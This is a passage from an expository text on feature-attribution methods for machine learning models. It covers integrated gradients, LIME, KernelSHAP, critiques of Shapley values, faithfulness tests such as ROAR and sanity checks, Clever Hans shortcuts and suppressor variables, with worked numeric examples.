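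Attributions computed along any other smooth path from the baseline to the input also satisfy completeness, so completeness gives no reason to choose the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a set of axioms singles out integrated gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove uniqueness under different conditions. One of these requires that no feature get a negative score if moving the features towards their actual values never lowers the output. Some researchers still prefer other paths, as in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025).

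The choice of baseline causes more trouble in practice. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested an entirely black one. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′, which is zero for a black pixel, so black pixels get no credit even if the model recognises a beetle by its black shell. A uniform grey baseline moves the problem to grey pixels. A blurred copy of the image avoids a fixed colour but gives little credit to large, even areas, which blurring barely changes. Averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the training images can give black pixels credit, but the scores then compare the image with a collection of others, which is harder to picture.

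A change of baseline can also reverse a score's sign, as it did with leave-one-out. With a baseline of 3 for both of Anna's blood values, the integrated gradients score for *a* is −2 instead of 2. Sarpong and Commey report that Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compared zero and average baselines for the same model and input and found that most features could change sign. They do not regard this as a fault if the analyst states the baseline. That is fair for blood values, but stating the baseline helps less with images, because no picture obviously represents the absence of a beetle.

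### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, asks which simple formula best imitates the model near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain the classification of a text, LIME makes many altered copies with random words removed and runs the model on each. It gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, typically exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls. It then fits a linear formula g with few terms, by minimising

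Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity,

where the sum covers the altered copies z. The coefficients of g are the scores. For images, LIME removes patches of similar pixels instead of words.

In a small version for Anna, removing a blood value sets it to 0. The model's outputs are 6 with both values kept, −6 with only a, 2 with only b and 0 with neither. If these four cases have weights of 1, ½, ½ and ¼, the best-fitting linear formula has coefficients of 0.67 for a and 8.67 for b. It predicts 4.89 for Anna, not 6, so the coefficients do not exactly account for her output. With equal weights, the coefficients are −1 and 7. Whether a seems to raise or lower Anna's output therefore depends on σ, which controls how much the distant cases count, and there is no agreed way to set it.

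Repeated runs can differ because LIME draws its copies at random. Suppose each run for Anna draws eight copies, using the first set of weights. If one run draws each of the four cases twice, feature a scores 0.67. If the next run draws "both kept" once, "only a" and "only b" twice each and "neither" three times, feature a scores −0.62. With two features, a program would use all four cases, but a 30-word sentence has over a billion cases.

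Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to this noise, because distant copies have little weight. But the nearby copies are a random sample too, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the sampling leaves statistical uncertainty in the explanation. Larger samples reduce it. Fixing the random seed makes every run give the same explanation but doesn't make it more accurate. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many modified versions of LIME, which change how it generates features, draws samples or fits the simple model.

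Lundberg and Lee found weights that make this regression return Shapley values. The formula must fit exactly when all features are present and when none are. A copy with k of the n features present gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. These weights treat a copy with one feature present the same as a copy with one feature missing, so they have nothing to do with closeness to the original. The method, called KernelSHAP, borrows LIME's regression to answer a different question.

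### When the methods agree

| Method | a, baseline 0 | b, baseline 0 | a, baseline 3 | b, baseline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 12 | −2 | 2 |
| Shapley values | −1 | 7 | −2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| LIME, weights 1, ½, ½, ¼ | 0.67 | 8.67 | −2 | 2 |

With a baseline of 3, all the methods agree about Anna because the model is exactly linear over the inputs they use. They disagree when the baseline is 0 because the model bends between the baseline and the input, and each method handles the bend differently. Agreement on real data may therefore mean only that the model is close to linear around those data.

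Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, the baseline, the path, the way of altering inputs and, for methods such as LRP, the rule for passing scores back. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices along with sample sizes, tests and known weaknesses. When two methods disagree, they advise first checking that both explain the same output, divide the input into the same features and use the same baseline, and then measuring the sampling error. Following this advice would prevent much confusion, but Anna's doctor still wouldn't know whether input a raised her score, because Shapley values and integrated gradients give opposite answers even with the same baseline and no sampling error.

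### Logical relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, reject Shapley values as a measure of importance. They start from sets of features whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature from it ends the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

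One example works like an alarm with three sensors and a switch. The alarm sounds if the switch is on and exactly one sensor is off. The switch and all three sensors are now on, so the alarm is silent. The three sensor readings guarantee silence whether the switch is on or off, and no other minimal set of inputs does. The sensors are therefore relevant and the switch is irrelevant.

If every combination of settings is equally likely, the Shapley values are 0.17 for the switch and −0.12 for each sensor. The switch, the irrelevant feature, has the largest score because learning that it is on raises the probability of the alarm sounding from 3/16 to 6/16 when nothing else is known. The switch stops mattering only once all three sensors are known, but its Shapley value also averages in its effect when fewer are known. These values are exact, so sampling error does not explain the result. The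 dispute about how to treat absent features does not explain it either, because independent replacement and conditioning give the same result when features are independent.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such cases exist for any number of features from four up. They also show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. These results don't establish how often this happens in trained models. Their proof that irrelevant features can have non-zero scores guarantees this for only about 250 of the 65,536 possible yes/no functions of four features, though they call this bound loose. NeurIPS did not accept the paper in 2023. *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), which makes the same argument with a decision tree.

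The argument depends on a premise stated in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), that attribution scores should be closely connected with the features that guarantee an output. A defender of Shapley values can reject this premise. Shapley's conditions require a score of zero only for a feature that never changes the expected output, and the switch does change it. On this view, the scores correctly explain why the output differs from the average, which is different from explaining what guarantees the output.

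Huang and Marques-Silva have a good answer for users who want to know what to change. An irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the output or to change it. Turning off any one sensor would set off the alarm, while flipping the switch would do nothing. But the switch has the highest score, so a technician who followed the scores would start there. Shapley values are therefore a poor guide to what to change, even though they give the average correctly.

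Logical relevance has weaknesses too. It does not rank the relevant features, and a guarantee can fail because of a combination of feature values that almost never occurs. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that the reasoning can also take a lot of computation.

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist, and point out that they used a well-established one. But a different definition changes the result in their example. For a set of features S, let v(S) be 1 if their values guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. Shapley's formula then gives each sensor a third and the switch nothing. An irrelevant feature always scores zero under this definition, because adding it to a set never creates a guarantee. The example therefore counts against averaging the output over unknown features, but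 not against Shapley's way of dividing the credit.

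## Faithfulness to the model

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. It depends on how people read the numbers, because a reader can draw a false conclusion about the model even from a correctly calculated Shapley value or gradient. Anna's gradient of 2 for blood value b is faithful if her doctor reads it as a rate of change, but not if the doctor concludes that b supplied 2 of her 6 points, since setting b to zero lowers her score by 12.

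Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a person would expect. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, define it as agreement with human rationales. People can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, but not its faithfulness. The heatmap that marked a copyright tag in a picture of a horse was implausible, but it correctly showed what the classifier relied on. If a method gives "the" a higher score than "great" in a film review, either the method has failed or the model really relies on "the", and the scores alone don't show which.

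A method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs and in repeated runs. Stability is usually welcome, but a faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly. In the model that scored Anna and Ben, increasing a raises the score until a passes b, then lowers it. A method that gave the same rate for a to two nearly identical patients on opposite sides of that point would be stable but wrong about at least one of them.

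Nobody can measure faithfulness directly. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out that anyone who knew what mattered to a model would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore look for effects that a faithful explanation should have.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the output falls. If the explanation has found the features the model uses, the output should fall faster than when features are removed in random order. The removal tests that compared AttnLRP with other methods work this way. For text, researchers often use two simpler measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the right label when the top-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness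 and low sufficiency.

The main objection to deletion tests is that the damaged inputs don't resemble the training data. Hooker and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a standard image network that labels 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained a new network on images damaged in this way, it reached 63.53%. Lost information therefore accounts for only about 13 of the 76 points, and most of the fall came from the images being unfamiliar to the network. An explanation method could do well on a deletion test by choosing pixels whose removal disrupts the network's output, whether or not the network normally relies on them.

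Milder replacements, such as patches from a blurred copy of the image, reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Deletion can also miss important features, as leave-one-out does in repetitive film reviews.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after every removal, a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They use an explanation method to score the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top 10%, 30% or more with the average colour, train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure their accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method, because the pixels it scored highest held more of the information a network needs.

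On three collections of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, at every fraction of pixels removed. (Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network.) They also did no better than a simple edge filter, which ignores the model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both calculate the gradients for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

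Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining has its own problem, because the test then measures a different model from the one that produced the explanation. Their artificial example shows how much this can matter. It has 16 features that share the same noise, but only four carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues rank the 12 uninformative features highest, as the worst possible explanation would. Removing these features quickly ruins a linear model's accuracy without retraining, whereas retrained models lose no accuracy until informative features are removed. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only retraining exposes the bad ranking.

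But a least-squares model fitted to such data gives weight to all 16 features, because the 12 help it cancel the noise in the other four. The 12 are suppressor variables, and the original model depends on them. A model retrained without them can instead combine the other four so that their noise cancels. Both results were correct, because a deletion test measures how much one particular model depends on its features, while ROAR measures which features matter in the data. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in a dataset.

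Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a map's ROAR score can improve even as the map loses all its information about the model. A simplified version of their proof uses two coins, where the label is whatever the first coin shows. Suppose a badly trained model relies on the second coin. A faithful explanation marks that coin, but removing it leaves the first, so a retrained model is always right and the explanation gets a bad score. If a procedure instead marks the first coin for every model, the retrained model does no better than chance, and the procedure gets the best possible score although its output has nothing to do with the model.

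Song and colleagues then tested whether something similar happens with real images. They blurred the maps from several methods using a filter with no access to the model or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second kind of filter improved it in 74, though some of the differences were small.

The likely reason is that blurred maps cut out solid areas. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds, retrained networks still labelled 71% correctly, presumably because the remaining pixels revealed what the missing ones had shown. When they removed one random rectangle of the same area, accuracy fell to 28%. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects.

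The shape of the removed region can also distort the score in the opposite direction. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If a method removes exactly the bird, the network may still recognise it from its outline, and a good explanation then gets a bad score. ROAD, a later variant of the test, is designed to reduce this effect, but blurring also improved 78 of 81 ROAD scores.

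### Scrambling the network

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a heatmap stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

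Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights to test whether each method's heatmaps would change. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed. These heatmaps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no model or training data. They are plausible because people expect to see relevance at the edges of an object such as a bird.

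With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still make out the bird. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the picture stays visible in the heatmap whatever the network does. An analyst who judged by eye could easily accept a heatmap from a network that had learned nothing.

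Later work questions what it means for a method to fail these tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observe that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit too, so the correct heatmap could look the same before and after training. They therefore built images containing a digit and sometimes a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object each network needed for its task, and both gave different heatmaps for a random network. The paper shows example heatmaps but does not count how often the methods succeeded. These examples still show that guided backpropagation's heatmaps sometimes depend on the model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*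 (2021), which reran the original sanity checks, found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified respond to scrambling.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking explanation methods by how much their heatmaps change when the model is randomized. A method that returned random numbers would get nearly the best score, because two random heatmaps are unrelated. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they have an unfair advantage in this ranking.

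Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should stay partly the same when the weights in a network's upper layers are scrambled. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the weights above them, so the lake should get no relevance before or after scrambling. Many networks also have connections that carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer in such a network, the scores for its 1,000 classes stayed close to their original values, so an LRP heatmap that barely changed was a fair description of the network's behavior.

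LRP and guided backpropagation score poorly when researchers rank explanation methods by randomising a model's weights, but Binder and colleagues found that both clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients in a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Several members of the team helped to invent LRP, and they concede that the deletion test is imperfect too. Their modest recommendation, which seems right, is to use randomisation to check whether an explanation depends on the weights at all, but not to rank the methods that pass.

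### Planting the right answer

Yona and Greenfeld used digits and shapes in a planted-truth test, in which researchers build data so that they know which feature an accurate model has to use. They then measure how much of the explanation falls on that feature. The test does not require damaging inputs or scrambling the network.

Such tests assume that an accurate model uses the intended feature. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, warn that high accuracy does not guarantee this. In another of Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The network was right about 77% of the time. When it was wrong, it may well have been using the baboon, in which case a heatmap marking the espresso would be unfaithful even though it matched the planted answer. Baer and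 colleagues add that planted-truth and deletion tests can disagree about the same explanation. They avoided the problem in their own study by simulating the classifier as well as the data, but they were studying whether correct explanations help people, which is a separate question.

### Words and positions in random text

Kamp and colleagues tested six attribution methods on data with no pattern to learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, and labelled each one at random. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer language model from 2024, ten times each on three such datasets, and recorded which token each method scored highest. Over many sequences, an unbiased method applied to a model with no preferences should give its highest score to every position and every kind of token equally often.

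The table gives the distance between the actual choices and an even spread, averaged over the three datasets. A distance of 0 means no preference, and 1 is the maximum.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient times input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
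| Integrated gradients times input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| SHAP (a version for text) | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The gradient had the strongest position preference for both models, and with ModernBERT it strongly favoured the start of the sequences of full stops and commas. Integrated gradients selected positions in the same sequences more evenly but favoured full stops over commas. ModernBERT, the newer model, had weaker position preferences on average and stronger word preferences. These patterns are unlikely to be due to chance alone, since Kamp and colleagues found that they differed significantly from those of random choices for every combination of model, method and dataset.

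The methods are less clearly at fault. They disagree about the same trained model, so the model alone can't account for all the preferences. But a language model that has learned nothing about random labels may still react more strongly to its first token than to its tenth, and a gradient that reflects this is correct. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that the distance from an even spread mixes the model's bias with the method's. The results do show that a high score for the first word of a sentence is weak evidence that the word's meaning mattered.

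The preferences also appeared on a task the models had learned almost perfectly, deciding whether a text describes causes and effects. Kamp and colleagues joined three causal sentences in all six orders, so that every sentence appeared equally often in each place. For BERT, the top-scoring word still came from the last sentence somewhat more often than it would if position had no effect.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not show any of this on the random text. Both were close to zero for every method, including the heavily biased gradient, because removing tokens hardly changed the output of models that were predicting at chance.

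### Comparison with untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, so some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases in AI where feature attributions and several other kinds of analysis produce plausible findings about networks with random weights.

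In one case, a BERT network with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the network's internal values correlate with whether a sentence is positive or negative, and a probe, a small classifier trained on those values, predicts the sentiment with some success. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on a jumbled version of the words, and a classifier can learn sentiment from the words. These results don't show that the network itself computes the sentiment.

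The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on random copies of the network and report only results that are clearly stronger in the trained network. With probes, this removed some false findings and made others look much smaller. Analysts can also scramble a single part of the network or use a partly trained copy, depending on the alternative they want to rule out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such comparisons a low bar because several incompatible explanations of the same trained network may pass.

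### What passing every test would establish

If a method passed all these tests, removing its top-scoring features would usually change the output more than removing others, and its scores would depend on what the network had learned. It would also find planted features and, in random text, would not consistently score certain words or positions higher than others. A developer could reasonably use such a method to decide which features to examine first.

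The developer would not know that the model works the way the explanation suggests. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace a language model's answer back to the prompt through the text the model generated in between. They report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%. They also call their method an abstraction rather than a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation, and it discards all negative influences. The gains are compatible with these limits because a graph can predict which parts of the prompt matter without matching the model's own steps.

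The tests also mostly average over many inputs, so a method that scores well may still give a wrong explanation for one applicant's loan decision. A good score would not protect the applicant from a dishonest lender either, because people can distort explanations without changing a model's predictions.

Even for a single case, the tests may not separate methods that contradict each other. With a baseline of 0, leave-one-out, Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME all rank Anna's b above her a. A deletion test therefore removes b first for all four, and her score goes from 6 to −6 and then to 0 each time. The results are identical even though a has a Shapley value of −1 and an integrated-gradients score of 2. Scrambling the weights would not separate the methods either, because all four depend on the weights.

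## Right answers for wrong reasons

In their best-known success, explanation methods exposed an accurate model that relied on something irrelevant. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, which turned each image into a long list of statistics about its small patches and classified the list. Both were highly accurate on several categories, including horses.

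### A tag in the corner

For some horse pictures, the network's LRP heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps mostly highlighted a tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. Lapuschkin and colleagues then found that about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing. The fault could not be detected from test accuracy because the horse pictures in the test set had the same tags.

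The heatmap was only preliminary evidence, which the researchers checked by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heatmap because they don't depend on LRP's rules for splitting relevance.

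Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from people who knew the answers.

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time takes a lot of work, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program, SpRAy, that groups similar ones. It found four ways in which the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses: by the horse and rider, by a tag in an upright picture, by a tag in a wide picture, and by hurdles and other riding equipment. A person still has to look at each group and decide what it represents and whether it is a fault. Hurdles, for instance, do appear with horses, but they don't help the classifier recognise a horse in a field.

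Whether a reason is wrong depends on where people will use the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played a video pinball game better than humans. Its heatmaps showed no relevance for the flippers, because it scored by nudging the table repeatedly. The game's software allowed this, but a real pinball machine would probably have ended the game.

### The same fault without labels

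Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for the Clever Hans effect in models trained without labels (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024; journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, 2025). Some of these models learn to match altered copies of the same picture, and others, such as CLIP, match pictures with their captions. Developers then train small classifiers on the numbers such a model produces for each picture, so one fault in the model can spread to many classifiers.

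Kauffmann and colleagues explained why a model treats two pictures as similar, since there is no label to explain here. Their method, BiLRP, divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each picture. Suppose a model describes each picture by a single number, and that number is 6 for each of two X-rays. LRP traces 5 of each 6 to printed text and 1 to the lungs. The similarity is the product of the two numbers, 36. Text paired with text accounts for 25 of this, lungs with lungs for 1, and text with lungs for 10.

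Real X-rays gave a similar result. Kauffmann and colleagues combined an old archive of chest X-rays without COVID-19 with a newer collection that had both infected and uninfected patients. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every test image from the old archive correctly, but in the newer collection it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 images of uninfected patients (40%, a rough figure given so few images). BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP's high similarity scores for pairs of infected patients came largely from writing on the images.

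They also measured how much accuracy several models lost when a shortcut stopped working.

| Model and task | Change to the test pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 8 kinds of truck | a logo on every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Barlow Twins, 16 kinds of fish | only pictures with people in them | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels, 16 kinds of fish | only pictures with people in them | 86.2% | 84.2% |
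| D2Neighbors, product defects | smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Barlow Twins learns by matching different crops of one photograph. It can often match them using just the person in the middle, so it can do well in training without learning much about the fish. The network trained with labels also did slightly worse on pictures with people, so Barlow Twins may have done worse on them partly because they are harder.

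D2Neighbors detects defects by measuring how far a photograph is from photographs of faultless products. It relied partly on fine-grained noise all over the image. When smoother resizing improved the pictures by removing this noise, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show such effects in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in every anomaly detector it studied.

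### Used but not informative

The source tag was associated with horses in the data, but a model can also depend on a feature that has no association with the right answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a minimal example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A target Y and a disturbance X₂ vary independently. One instrument records X₁ = Y − X₂, and another records X₂. The best model is X₁ + X₂, which equals Y exactly.

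Suppose Y is 1 and X₂ is 3. Then X₁ is −2 and the model's output is −2 + 3 = 1. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input, the basic LRP rule, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give X₁ a score of −2 and X₂ a score of 3. X₂ gets the larger score, even though knowing X₂ alone doesn't help predict Y.

X₂ is a suppressor variable because it improves the predictions only by cancelling the disturbance in X₁. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model compares a patient's pressure with what is normal for their age.

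Conditional Shapley values have the same problem. If Y and X₂ follow normal distributions around zero with variances of 1 and 9, the expected output is −0.2 given only that X₁ is −2, 0 given only X₂, and 1 given both. The Shapley values are 0.4 for X₁ and 0.6 for X₂.

With the same variances, the best linear model explains the following shares of the variation in Y.

| Features available | Variation in Y explained |
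|---|---|
| X₁ only | 10% |
| X₂ only | 0% |
| X₁ and X₂ | 100% |

X₂ gives information about Y only when X₁ is also known. For example, if X₁ is −2, then Y is 1 when X₂ is 3 and 0 when X₂ is 2. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a conditional dependence.

"The model uses this feature" can mean that changing the feature's value changes the output, or that the feature alone helps predict the target. Here, "uses" has only the first meaning, and a feature that fits the second is called "informative". The source tag was informative in that collection, and the Fisher vector classifier used it, but the neural network barely did. The model X₁ + X₂ uses X₂, although X₂ isn't informative.

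### The case against popular attribution methods

Haufe and colleagues begin their argument with what people want from feature scores. They want to check models and data, make scientific discoveries, and find out what to change in order to get a different result. Haufe and colleagues then claim that scores can serve these purposes only if a feature with a non-zero score is informative about the target. They call this the statistical association property:

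score of Xⱼ is not zero ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent.

Haufe and colleagues cite proofs that suppressors get non-zero scores from many popular methods, including gradients, LRP, LIME, integrated gradients and both kinds of Shapley value. They conclude that none of these methods can reliably serve the three purposes.

Wilming and colleagues give some of the proofs, using a slightly more realistic example. X₁ is the target plus noise, and X₂, the suppressor, is a second noise correlated with the first. If the noises have variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear model has weights of 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. Deletion tests don't expose the problem, because deleting X₂ does make the predictions worse, as deleting the suppressors did in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data.

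The mathematics is sound, but the statistical association property is too strict for some discoveries. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch alone gives any information about the light, so a method with this property must give both a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues mention a disease caused by an interaction between unknown genes as something people hope to discover with explainable AI, and such genes could behave like the switches. This objection does not affect the weaker conclusion that a high score is not enough to show that a feature is informative.

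### Editing an input and changing the world

Someone can change X₂ by typing a different number into the model or by changing the real disturbance. The results differ because the real disturbance also affects X₁.

| Change | X₁ | X₂ | Output | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone types 4 for X₂ | −2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The real X₂ rises to 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone raises the real X₁ by 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

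The scores correctly predict what happens when someone types a different number into the model. They wrongly predict the effect of a real change in X₂, which alters neither the output nor the target. Raising X₁ changes the output but not the target, much as lowering a fever doesn't cure the infection. Because X₁ is informative, even a method with the statistical association property could select it as a feature to change. Haufe and colleagues accept this and call the property necessary but not sufficient.

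One reply to their argument is that an attribution explains the model, not the world. This fits Janzing and colleagues' distinction between a real feature and the number someone enters for it. The model does add X₂ to X₁, so a score of 3 is correct, and anyone who concludes from it that X₂ predicts Y has misread it.

Haufe and colleagues answer that people who ask for explanations usually need to know about the world as well as the model. A doctor who sees a high score for age, and knows that age has nothing to do with the disease, may reject a good model. A scientist may announce X₂ as a discovery, and a hospital may try to treat it. Knowing how the model combines its inputs would not prevent any of these mistakes, because the weights would be the same if X₁ and X₂ were two independent pieces of evidence about Y.

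This answer is convincing for discovery and for choosing what to change, but only partly for debugging. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag with LRP, which lacks the statistical association property, and confirmed it with edits that tested only the model. They needed knowledge of the world only to judge that a tag isn't part of a horse. A developer also has good reason to know about a suppressor, because if the instrument that records X₂ breaks and reads 0, the model's output in the example falls from 1 to −2.

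To decide what to do about a feature, however, the developer has to know how the data arose as well as the feature's score. The tag and X₂ can have equally high scores, but a classifier that stops using the tag should do better on new pictures, while a model that stops using X₂ loses most of its accuracy.

### Simple models and a proposed repair

Haufe and colleagues say that simple models share the problem. Anyone can read the formula X₁ + X₂, but a reader could wrongly infer from its weights of 1 and 1 that the two features are equally good evidence for Y. Sparse models, which use few features, leave less to investigate, but any of the remaining features could be a suppressor. A readable formula still lets the reader see exactly how the model computes its output.

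For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy called Pattern in 2014. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output over the data, instead of by its weight. The model's output, X₁ + X₂, equals Y, which has no covariance with X₂, so X₂ scores zero. X₁ scores 1 if Y has a variance of 1. These scores show which features are informative, but a developer who saw only them would not know that the model fails when the second instrument breaks.

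*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method first fits a linear formula near the case to be explained, as LIME does. It then calculates each feature's covariance with that formula's output across real training cases, giving nearby cases more weight.

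One small example has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. The ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. If s₁ is 1, s₂ is 2 and d is 1, the gradients are 2, 1 and −1, so x₃ gets a nonzero score even though it contains only the disturbance. But the linear formula with these gradients as weights, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃, equals 2s₁ + s₂, which doesn't contain d. Its covariance with x₃ is therefore zero, so PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of zero, and its scores for the three features are in the proportions 2, 1 and 0.

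The zero is exact only if the method uses a wide neighbourhood. In a very narrow one, the features vary almost equally and independently, and the proportions return to 2, 1 and −1. The example also supports the objection about the two switches. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone gives any information about the label, so PatternLocal's sensible scores for them break the statistical association property.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which they knew which pixels were informative. It did better than the other methods in most of the non-linear tasks. When the shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, it beat the other explanation methods, but simple edge filters did as well or better. On brain scans with artificial lesions, its average error was 0.166, compared with 0.171 for LIME, and both did worse than the other explanation methods. The comparison may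 also slightly favor PatternLocal, because the researchers tuned each method's settings using the known answers, which nobody has for real data, and PatternLocal had more settings to tune than most of the other methods.

### Correcting the model

If people know that a feature is irrelevant, they can train a model not to use it. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a way to do this in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Someone marks the irrelevant features in each training example, and training then minimises, in simplified form,

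prediction error + λ × Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²,

where the sum covers only the marked features and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

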